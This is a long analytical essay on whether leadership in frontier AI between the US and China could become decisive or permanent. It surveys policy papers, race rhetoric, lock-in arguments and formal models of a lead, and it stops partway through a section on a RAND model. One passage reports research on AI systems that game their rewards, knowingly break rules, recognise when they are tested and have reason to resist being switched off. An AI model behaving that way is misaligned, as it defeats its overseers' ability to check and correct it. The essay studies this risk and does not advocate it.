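# Is leadership in AI "civilisation-defining", and what would a lasting lead require?

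## What is being claimed, and what counts as a lead

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. American companies build the strongest of these models, and Chinese companies build most of the close rivals. Politicians, officials and executives in both countries argue that leadership in this technology will bring far more than a profitable industry. In the boldest versions of this argument, the leading country will hold a military edge, set the rules for AI and perhaps put itself beyond the reach of any rival.

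"Civilisation-defining" is a label for this family of claims. The phrase has no single author, and people who hold some version of the view disagree about what leadership would bring and even about what a country would have to lead in.

### How its holders state the claim

The fullest recent statement is *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. It describes two possible versions of 2028, the year by which the company expects "transformative AI", systems it likens to a "country of geniuses in a data center". In one, the US government has tightened its export controls (legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or models to another country) and has curbed distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a US laboratory makes a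 large jump in 2028, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to set rules and norms. In the other, the US government has done little. Chinese models trail by a few months, and China makes up the difference by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

Anthropic gives several reasons for caring which future arrives. Repression has always needed human enforcers, and capable AI could remove the need. An armed force could field a new AI capability within weeks. Better models would speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in one technology would spread to others. A close race would also tempt companies on both sides to skimp on safety testing. These reasons all rest on the premise that the political system in which the most advanced AI emerges will shape the norms for the technology in general, which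 Anthropic asserts more than it argues for. The scenarios are illustrations, and Anthropic gives no probabilities for them. The figure of 12 to 24 months is the lead Anthropic thinks its preferred policies might secure, not a measurement of an existing one.

The US government had made a broader claim the year before, in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In it, the Trump administration declared that the country was in a race for "global dominance", which it compared to the space race, and predicted that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes President Trump's statement in the plan that breakthroughs in technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power". An ecosystem is a much looser idea than the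 best model, since it includes chips, data centres, software, firms and customers. The White House wanted the most powerful systems, the most inventive uses of them, and foreign countries that build on American hardware and standards.

Chinese official language varies with the audience. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI a new focus of international competition, set out to build a "first-mover advantage" and aimed to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, as translated in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, a top body of the Communist Party, that China had to "win superiority" in AI and master high-end chips and basic software for itself, according to the state news agency's report, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central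 Committee Politburo* (2025). The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, in Euclera's translation, describes a "historic opportunity", calls for a "dominant position" in technology and promises "unconventional measures" for integrated circuits and other weak points. Readers disagree about the plan's tone. Researchers interviewed for MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) noted its confidence, while Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found its tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

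The emphasis shifts to cooperation when the audience is foreign. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He plainly thinks the stakes are large, since he compared AI to electricity, the internet and the steam engine, which "heralded the industrial civilization". He also welcomed the opening of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and promised developing countries 5,000 training places. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, read the speech as diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. That seems fair, since hosting an international body on AI is one way to gain a say over the rules. Four months later, in his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO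 Summit* (2026), Xi presented AI to business leaders mostly as a field for partnership and growth.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives some reasons to doubt that Beijing believes the boldest version of the claim. China's main blueprint, the "AI+" initiative, concerns the spread of AI through existing industries and never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. The new Five-Year Plan promises only to explore paths towards AGI. The Chinese state has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a national AGI project would require. This is decent evidence of China's stated priorities but weaker evidence of what its leaders privately expect, and it doesn't support the idea that China isn't competing at all.

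### Three strengths of the claim

These statements combine claims that need different evidence. The mildest is that AI leadership brings large economic and military gains. Testing it requires comparing output, productivity or military performance in the leading country with that in a competent follower. Evidence that AI is useful is not enough, because if a country whose models are six months older can automate the same offices and guide the same drones, the gains go to whoever uses AI well and leadership adds little. The value of a short lead also depends on how quickly armed forces adopt new systems. It could be valuable in war if they can field new capabilities in weeks, as Anthropic claims, but it may expire before anyone has used it if they take years to buy and absorb them.

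A stronger claim is that the leader will set rules and standards for decades. Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* describes the contest as one over the world's future standards for freedom, privacy and human dignity, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects the contest to redefine norms of conflict and state power. But there are different kinds of standards, and the technology leader doesn't necessarily set them all. Engineering conventions tend to follow whatever most people use. Laws come from governments, which can regulate a foreign product without having built one. The values in a model's answers come from its developer, at least until someone retrains the model, which is fairly easy with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

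So the useful evidence is the record of earlier technological leaders and whose models the rest of the world adopts. The word "decades" needs the most support. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) remarks that victories in the nuclear and space races "haven't lasted long or meant much". That is a journalist's quick and arguable verdict, but it shows that the White House settles little by invoking the space race.

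The strongest claim is that the leader reaches a position nobody can reverse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The mechanism usually proposed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, so the leading country pulls further ahead. Economic statistics are of little use in judging this claim. The more relevant evidence is whether the gap between countries widens as AI takes over more of the research, and whether others can catch up (by copying, buying, stealing or rediscovering what the leader has) faster than the leader advances. History offers limited help, because earlier technologies did not do the research on their own successors. The claim also needs an explanation of the last step, from a temporary lead to lock-in,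 an arrangement of power or values so entrenched that it lasts for a very long time.

Anthropic's position falls between long influence and permanence. The company writes of a chance to "lock in" its lead of 12 to 24 months and imagines a cycle in which the lead attracts allies and the allies strengthen the lead. But it also warns against the word "race", saying there is no finish line, and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". A two-year lead by itself means only that the follower will have the leader's current models in two years. The lead becomes irreversible only if it keeps growing, or if the leader does something in the meantime that nobody can undo.

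### Four kinds of lead

Who is ahead depends on what one counts. A capability lead is how far one country's best models are ahead of another's, usually measured in months. A lead in compute means having more and better chips and data centres. A lead in adoption means a country's firms, government agencies and armed forces use AI more, or use it better. A lead in worldwide distribution means other countries rely on the leading country's models and hardware.

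Anthropic divides the contest slightly differently, into four "fronts": intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and resilience (political stability while AI upends the economy). It doesn't list compute separately because it regards compute as an ingredient of every front. It ranks intelligence first, since better models drive both adoption and exports. But it concedes that China could overcome a deficit in intelligence if it integrated slightly weaker AI faster and sold it cheaply enough around the world. The country with the best models could therefore still lose the contest as Anthropic defines it.

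Different countries can hold these leads at the same time, and to some extent they may already. In 2025 the White House said America led in models, hardware performance and data-centre construction, and in May 2026 Anthropic said the best American models were at least several months ahead. China has bet more deliberately on adoption. GMF's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the new Five-Year Plan favours broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. Analysts at JPMorganChase also see China expecting scale and the integration of AI into physical systems to matter more than having the best model.

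Betting on AI is not the same as leading in it. *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* (Hope, 2025) reports the planners' forecast that AI will underpin practically every sector by 2035, but also experts' warnings that the efforts so far are superficial.

It is even less clear who leads in distribution. According to Caixin, Chinese firms have won global market share through low prices and open-source releases. Anthropic says businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models less than they adopt closed frontier models. Both could be right if Chinese models do well among developers and in poorer markets while American models keep the corporate customers. Any ranking depends on whether it counts downloads, revenue or data centres.

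*The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States and China are not converging on the same path to leadership, so it is wrong to picture a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". This is a good objection to loose talk of winning, but it doesn't address the narrower argument that one of these leads, the lead in capability, might eventually decide the others.

### What goes into a lead

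All of this depends on six inputs. Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train models, run experiments and serve users, and Anthropic ranks it above the others. Energy powers the data centres, and the White House admits that American capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. Developers need capital to pay for chips and power long before customers' payments cover them. Talent means researchers and engineers. The State Council thought China was badly short of them in 2017, but Anthropic now describes China's as world-class. Data is the text, code, images and records from which models learn, and Xi told the Politburo that China has plenty of it. Know-how is a laboratory's knowledge of how to combine the other inputs, including algorithmic progress, which means better methods that give the same capability for less compute.

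People disagree about how far one input can substitute for another. Anthropic argues that algorithmic progress depends on compute, because finding better methods takes many experiments, which require chips. On this view, a lead in chips produces a lead in methods, and then a durable lead in models. Others worry that a shortage of chips will push Chinese laboratories to innovate in ways that shrink the American lead. Anthropic replies that such innovation has not yet made up for the shortage. It attributes the closeness of Chinese models to a combination of talent, smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad and the distillation of American models. If so, the United States has a real advantage in compute, but these workarounds have been eroding it, and whether the lead lasts depends heavily on whether anyone can stop them.

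### How the race framing entered US policy

American alarm about an AI race dates largely from China's 2017 plan. In 2018, according to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. According to Chinascope, Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, with 15 members and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as chair.

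The leaders of the NSCAI warned in the introduction to its 2021 final report that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". One passage, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) quotes, is as broad as the civilisation-defining claim: "AI is going to reorganize the world." The commission called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. But it was less absolute than some of its successors. Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the commission thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology.

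In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Williams (2025) dates a new era of US-China competition from these two events. According to Transformer, the strongest form of the claim also reached the White House in these years. Key officials grew concerned about AGI, for which chips were the obvious chokepoint. The idea spread in policy circles that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first.

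The second Trump administration still treated AI as a race but defined winning differently. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). An executive order that month made "global AI dominance" the goal (quoted in R Street Institute, *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*). But several of Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was close. For David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a lead in distribution.

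By autumn 2026 the US and Chinese governments were discussing AI directly, and critics on both sides were attacking the "race" metaphor. Liu and Widder argue that it deserves more scrutiny than it gets. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) asks whether the leading powers can compete and cooperate without rivalry turning into domination. Beijing Review is a Chinese state publication, and Beijing has its own reasons to dislike a framing that Washington uses to justify export controls.

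American companies have reasons to like it. Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI, which both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. It also reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer discloses in the article that its own main funder has close links with Anthropic. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise for the plan from technology firms, while a critic in Defense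 One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts* (2025) called it a "Silicon Valley wishlist".

This doesn't make the claim false, but it does mean that the number of executives who repeat it is poor evidence that it is true. The executives also disagree about what follows from it. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls "misguided" and holds that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, whose models compete with Chinese ones, wants the controls tightened.

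## The argument that a lead could become permanent

The idea that a leading country could gain a lead no rival could close comes mostly from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, named after a hypothetical AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote his standard for a decisive strategic advantage, "complete world domination". That requires much more than being the strongest country, which the United States has been for decades without being able to dictate to North Korea.

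The definition does not specify how long the advantage lasts. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a newer definition, under which the holder must also be able to "sustain that position indefinitely", and calls the technical possibility of such an advantage "deeply uncertain". Winning dominance and keeping it are different feats, so it is clearer to treat them separately. Keeping it is a matter of lock-in, and *What is lock in* collects several definitions of that term. In addition to long duration, the physicist Jess Riedel's definition requires a "singleton" (Bostrom's word for a world order with one decision-maker at the top) whose values never change.

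Put together, the argument for a permanent lead has five premises:

1. AI becomes transformative, speeding up science, industry and weapons development far beyond what people could manage.
2. One country gets there first, by a margin that matters.
3. It turns the margin into power before its rivals can respond.
4. It stays in control of its own AI systems.
5. It entrenches the position that results.

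In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion into three camps by how much of this argument each accepts. Those who hold the "dominance doctrine" accept nearly all of it and expect whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" agree that AI will be that powerful but expect people to lose control of it, leaving humanity extinct or permanently disempowered. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" doubt the argument's first step, at least in its dramatic form, and expect AI to take over much human work, perhaps nearly all of it, without giving anyone a weapon that beats all others. Amadori and colleagues admit that the camps overlap and that many experts hedge.

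### How long a lead would have to be

The best-known argument that a short lead could be decisive is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, inventing new technology day and night. A century of military progress could then fit into less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years would equal at least 20 or 30 years of progress at the old pace. If recursive self-improvement led to a very rapid take-off, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because in that time the leader's systems might go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it.

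Many AI researchers take this kind of acceleration seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

In a RAND collection, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon makes the obvious objection that ideas are only the start. If an AI came up with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, someone would still have to build the factories, and an armed force would still have to work out how to use the drones, which would take thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with each other. This seems right to me as a point about speed,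 but it doesn't refute the premise, because the transformation could still happen slowly. The delay matters because it gives rivals time.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments that scrap safety rules for speed rely on a "durable lead assumption" that the record contradicts. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between models' answers, the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. These gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

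Abiri's explanation is that AI spreads through many channels at once. Running a model of a given standard became about 280 times cheaper between late 2022 and late 2024. About two-thirds of the new foundation models released in 2023 were open source, and researchers who change jobs take their know-how with them. DeepSeek trained its January 2025 model on export-restricted chips for only $6 million, though Abiri concedes that full development probably cost much more.

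This is good evidence that leads were short in 2024, but the near-disappearance of the gap on MMLU probably exaggerates the convergence. An exam has a maximum score, and two models that both approach it will look alike even if one is much better at harder work. The evidence also doesn't cover the situation Aschenbrenner has in mind, because people still did most of the research in 2024. Abiri himself writes that sacrificing safety rules for a year of superiority might be rational if it brought decisive benefits. So he and Aschenbrenner could agree that leads last months and still disagree about how much a few months matter.

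A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* gives the best reply to Abiri. Leaks, spying and the ordinary spread of ideas happen at a human pace. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, ideas would not leak 100 times faster. In the six months a follower needed to copy a method, the leader would make what used to be 50 years of progress.

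The reply works well against the slow spread of know-how but less well against theft of the AI itself, because a stolen copy of the automated researcher could start work immediately. Aschenbrenner, the most prominent advocate of the strong claim, thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or even the trained model, and run its own take-off. He therefore expected the lead to vanish unless the laboratories improved their security.

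### Turning a lead into power

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological gap can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. A coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would defeat these too. He says better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

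Fearon finds this very unlikely. He argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army. North Korea's economy is tiny next to America's or China's, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. To overcome such an arsenal, an attacker would need either a first strike that disarmed its opponent or a nearly perfect defence.

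A disarming strike would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden cache at about the same time. That involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse, so the attacker's AI, however good, would have no real test data from which to estimate the odds of success. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its moves at random, so that no intelligence could predict them. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered by a smuggler or an underwater drone.

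One can always answer that a superintelligence would find a way to disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that people speculating about this may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that if we may imagine any capability, no policy makes sense except destroying all AI work everywhere. His argument is stronger, because he describes specific obstacles and his opponents mostly describe an unknown. It is weakest when time is short, because countermeasures take years to build and a country that didn't notice its rival's breakthrough wouldn't start building them. He also concedes that an AI able to cripple an opponent's military communications could greatly strengthen conventional attacks, at least in the short run.

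A country might become dominant without war. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leader in AI could become so rich that other countries no longer mattered. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. But if growth speeds up as an economy advances, the leader always grows faster than its followers, and the ratio between them keeps widening. Forethought concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to. The analysis does not cover whether other countries would intervene by force. By Fearon's logic, a nuclear-armed rival with 1% of world output would still be hard to invade. It might keep its government and territory but lose nearly all influence over everything else. That would fall short of Bostrom's "complete world domination" but could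 still be irreversible.

Rivals might also refuse to wait. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that sole possession of superintelligence could be overwhelming. They compare its holder to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs (a comparison Amadori and colleagues quote), and for that reason they expect great powers to stop each other from getting it. They argue that a state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Knowing this, the rival would hold back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

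Rendall and colleagues doubt it would work so neatly. Cyberattacks might fail, and leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction won't risk much to prevent it. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival over computing that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

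Leaders' beliefs matter as much as the facts here. In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller points out that even if a disarming strike is unrealistic, fear that a rival will soon be capable of one could provoke an attack. He adds that covert sabotage is hard to deter, since a victim who can't identify the culprit can't retaliate. Sabotage therefore weakens the case for a permanent lead, but this offers little comfort, because rivals have more reason to strike when a country seems to be pulling ahead.

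### Who would be in control

A country leads in AI only as long as its AI systems do what the country wants. If the systems pursue aims of their own and people can't stop them, neither the United States nor China has won.

Rendall and colleagues explain why this could happen. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good results, but a reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Some have knowingly broken rules to do so. Developers also reward a system for what it does and learn little about why it does it, so a system that behaves well in the laboratory may behave differently once deployed. This is harder to check because recent models can often tell when someone is testing them. Whatever a system's aims, more resources and a better chance of survival would usually help it achieve them, so a badly aligned superintelligence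 would have reason to resist being switched off.

How likely this is remains in dispute. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence, which concluded that it is hard to be very confident either way. Advocates of racing have two replies. The first, reported by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that research on control depends on having advanced systems to study, and perhaps on getting those systems to help. Slowing down would therefore delay that research as well as the danger. The second, from Aschenbrenner, is that a comfortable lead gives a country time to work on safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check its systems, but one only two months ahead would have "no margin at all".

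This point has some merit, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. The faster AI improves, the more decisive a short lead becomes, and the less time anyone has to make sure the new systems are safe. A leader that used six months of its lead on safety checks would give up the months that were supposed to make it dominant. Much the same conditions therefore favour both a decisive advantage and a loss of control.

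Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off. Each side scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A side that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Only the order of these scores matters, and it makes racing the better choice whatever the other side does. But the lone racer scores 4 only if it can control what it builds. If the risk of losing control is large enough, that score falls below 3, and each country does better to hold back as long as its rival does.

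### Whether the position would last

Past empires and dictatorships have all ended, so the argument has to include a reason why one built on AI would not. Aschenbrenner goes further than Anthropic's point about human enforcers, arguing that a robotic army and police force that obeyed one person perfectly would also end coups and uprisings.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the fullest treatment. It examines what has made past institutions unstable, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, rebellion, and changes in technology or society that favoured new values. The paper argues that AGI could in principle deal with all of these. Digital storage can preserve a detailed statement of a regime's aims without error, AI systems that don't age could carry out those aims, and a regime with no serious rival could prevent most outside disruptions.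 The paper claims that such stability is feasible, and treats whether it is likely or desirable as separate questions.

Lock-in is feasible, but some sympathetic writers wouldn't claim much more than that. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued at length that this may be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his own case in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". One difficulty is that people can change how they apply a text even when the text itself is preserved. If the AI systems in charge must keep learning, their values may shift too. A regime could keep early copies of its systems to supervise the later ones, but the early copies would then have to judge a world they didn't understand.

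Overwhelming power also doesn't always get a state what it wants. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, points to American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Iraq is evidence for both sides of the argument, because the United States could destroy its army in days but then struggled for years to shape its politics. Mateusz calls all three wars an "abject failure", which is too harsh for Iraq, where the war did remove the regime. His other example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have driven off outsiders with Stone Age weapons. That example is less persuasive, since no state has badly wanted the island. His better point is that a leader usually wants to impose its values without doing things it finds morally unacceptable. A state without such scruples would find dominance easier.

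It's also unclear who would be entrenched. Amadori and colleagues note that a state that won the race might not remain internally stable. If AI lets a handful of people do without soldiers and officials, the head of a government or an AI project might seize power. That person's permanent hold on power would hardly count as national leadership.

### How the answer depends on the kind of progress

Most of these disputes depend on a few facts about AI that nobody yet knows. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) identify three of these unknowns in their *Foreign Affairs* article, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government before going to law school. They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning very strong in some areas, weak in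 others and subject to limits. They also ask whether a rival can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on using existing AI. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What follows, according to Sullivan and Feldman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race; the winner's advantages could endure |
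| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States stands alone at the top, though perhaps not permanently |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | All-out proliferation |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American lead that others can soon end |
| 5 | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Racing | A grinding innovation race with lower stakes |
| 6 | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
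| 7 | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Racing | A race to spread AI systems around the world |
| 8 | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Not racing | AI resembles earlier technologies, and deployment decides who leads |

A permanent lead is a serious prospect only in the first two worlds, where superintelligence is possible and copying it is hard. Even there, Sullivan and Feldman treat a lead that nobody can ever close as only the extreme case of World One, and in World Two they expect China to start racing "overnight" once America succeeds. China's strategy affects who leads and by how much, but it can't make a lead permanent if breakthroughs are easy to copy.

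The eight worlds aren't equally likely, so two out of eight doesn't mean a probability of one in four. Governments can also influence which world comes about. Sullivan and Feldman note that American policy, such as export controls, can make catching up harder or easier, and that Beijing's choice to race will depend partly on what it thinks of the other two questions. Their scheme also takes the American point of view throughout. World Two is the one Beijing would want to avoid, which gives it a good reason to race.

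### Putting numbers on the argument

A worked example shows how the five premises combine. The figures are invented. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that AI becomes transformative. If it does, there is a 0.5 chance that one country gets there first by a margin that matters. If that happens too, the chance that the country turns its margin into power in time is 0.4. It then has a 0.6 chance of keeping control of its systems and, if it keeps control, a 0.5 chance of entrenching its position. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, so the chance of the whole sequence is their product:

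0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.048

That is about 5 per cent, even though most of the steps seemed at least as likely as not. But the result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates, and nobody can defend estimates of this kind to within 0.1. Adding 0.1 to every figure raises the result to 11 per cent, and subtracting 0.1 lowers it to below 2 per cent.

A subtler problem is that the steps share causes. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that AI research becomes explosively fast, that a permanent lead is practically impossible if it doesn't, and that the remaining four steps have chances of 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7 if it does. The overall chance is then about 4 per cent, close to the first answer, but someone who became convinced that the explosion was under way should immediately raise the estimate to 17 per cent. You can't see this dependence from a single figure. The result also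 depends on how finely one divides the argument, since adding steps tends to lower the product, and on whether one has overlooked other ways a lead could become permanent.

A five per cent chance would still be high if the outcome were permanent. People insure their houses against much smaller risks, even though a house can be rebuilt. If a bad regime might last for thousands of years, a modest chance of preventing it could justify considerable effort.

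However, the same reasoning applies to losing control. In the first example, the chance that a country gains decisive power and then fails to control its AI is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent, which is higher than the chance of a permanent lead. Anyone who would race because of the 5 per cent also has to count the 6.4 per cent, which racing may well increase. Mateusz separates several claims that advocates tend to treat as one. An AI that confers decisive advantage may be possible in principle but not achievable soon enough to justify the investment. Even if it is achievable and American dominance would be good for America, racing may not be the best choice once rivals have reacted.

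The weaker versions of the civilisation-defining claim don't require every step in the chain. In the example, the probability that AI becomes transformative and one country gains a meaningful margin is 0.4, about eight times the probability of the full sequence. To make large economic and military gains, the leader has to use its margin well, but it doesn't have to disarm a nuclear power or build a regime that never falls, and AI doesn't have to reach superintelligence. The weaker claims could therefore hold in several scenarios where a permanent lead is impossible. Setting rules for decades requires more, because other countries have to adopt the leader's systems and keep using them. Even so, the leader's rules could remain in force if it lost its technical edge after ten years, as long as enough of the world had built on them by then.

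## Models of how a lead grows or shrinks

A lead lasts if the leader advances at least as fast as the follower. CNAS argued in July 2025 that an advantage in compute would compound, so the gap between American and Chinese AI should widen, but in Abiri's figures the gap had been narrowing until early that year. Formal models can't settle whether the gap will widen, because nobody has measured most of the quantities in them, but they show what each side has to assume.

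### A one-line model

The following equation is made up for illustration and comes from no published work:

dG/dt = a + (f − d)G

G is the lead in months, where one month is the progress the follower makes in a month today. The leader gains *a* months every month from better inputs, such as more chips. The follower closes a share *d* of the gap each month. The last term, *f*, is feedback from the lead, the extra progress the leader makes because it has better AI to do its research.

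Suppose a = 0.5, d = 0.1 and f = 0. A leader starting level with its rival gains half a month in the first month. As the lead grows, the follower has more to copy. When the lead reaches five months, the follower catches up as fast as the leader pulls ahead (0.1 × 5 = 0.5), so the lead stops growing. In general, the lead settles at a/(d − f). Halving d doubles it to 10 months, but so does keeping d at 0.1 and raising f to 0.05, so we can't tell from the size of a lead whether weak copying or strong feedback produced it.

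If *f* is greater than *d*, the lead grows without limit. With *f* = 0.15, a lead of five months becomes 17 after one year and 40 after two. But a lead can also grow for years before levelling off. With *f* = 0.09, it eventually settles at 50 months and takes nearly six years to get halfway there. Several years of a widening gap would therefore be weak evidence that the gap will never close.

### The RAND model

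*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma, sets out a much fuller model. The title term is an economic counterpart to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. It means a state of competition in which a lead reinforces itself until no feasible policy would let the follower restore the balance.

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and follows five gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is how much more productive the leader's methods are. The deployment gap, z, is how much more AI labour the leader puts to work. The hardware gap, h, covers chips, data centres and power, and the capital gap, k, covers other productive assets. The income gap, y, compares output per person. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Four equations connect them:

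dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

y = α·k + (1 − α)(x + z)

The first equation describes technology. The leader starts with a temporary advantage, φ, and learns from using AI at a rate β. Only running systems produce this learning, so the smaller of z and h limits it. The term λx is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. If λ is negative, knowledge leaks to the follower and the gap shrinks; at λ = −0.14, it would halve in about five years. A positive λ means that better AI helps produce still better AI, which widens the gap.

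In the second equation, better technology encourages deployment (ρ), the follower's imitation shrinks the deployment gap (λz), and a shortage of hardware holds deployment back (τ). In the third, the richer economy buys more hardware (μ), while the follower's own construction shrinks the hardware gap (λh). ξ and ψ are temporary head starts in deployment and hardware. The fourth equation adds up the income gap, with h replacing z when hardware is short.

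Sytsma runs the model with two kinds of capital market. In the fast version, investment responds to productivity immediately, and the income gap becomes x + z. In the slow version, the capital gap moves gradually towards the income gap: dk/dt = δ(y − k), where δ is the rate at which capital wears out.

#### Three routes to a runaway lead

An intelligence explosion is the simplest route to a growing lead. A positive λx is enough, because the other parameters are never strong enough to cancel it within Sytsma's ranges.

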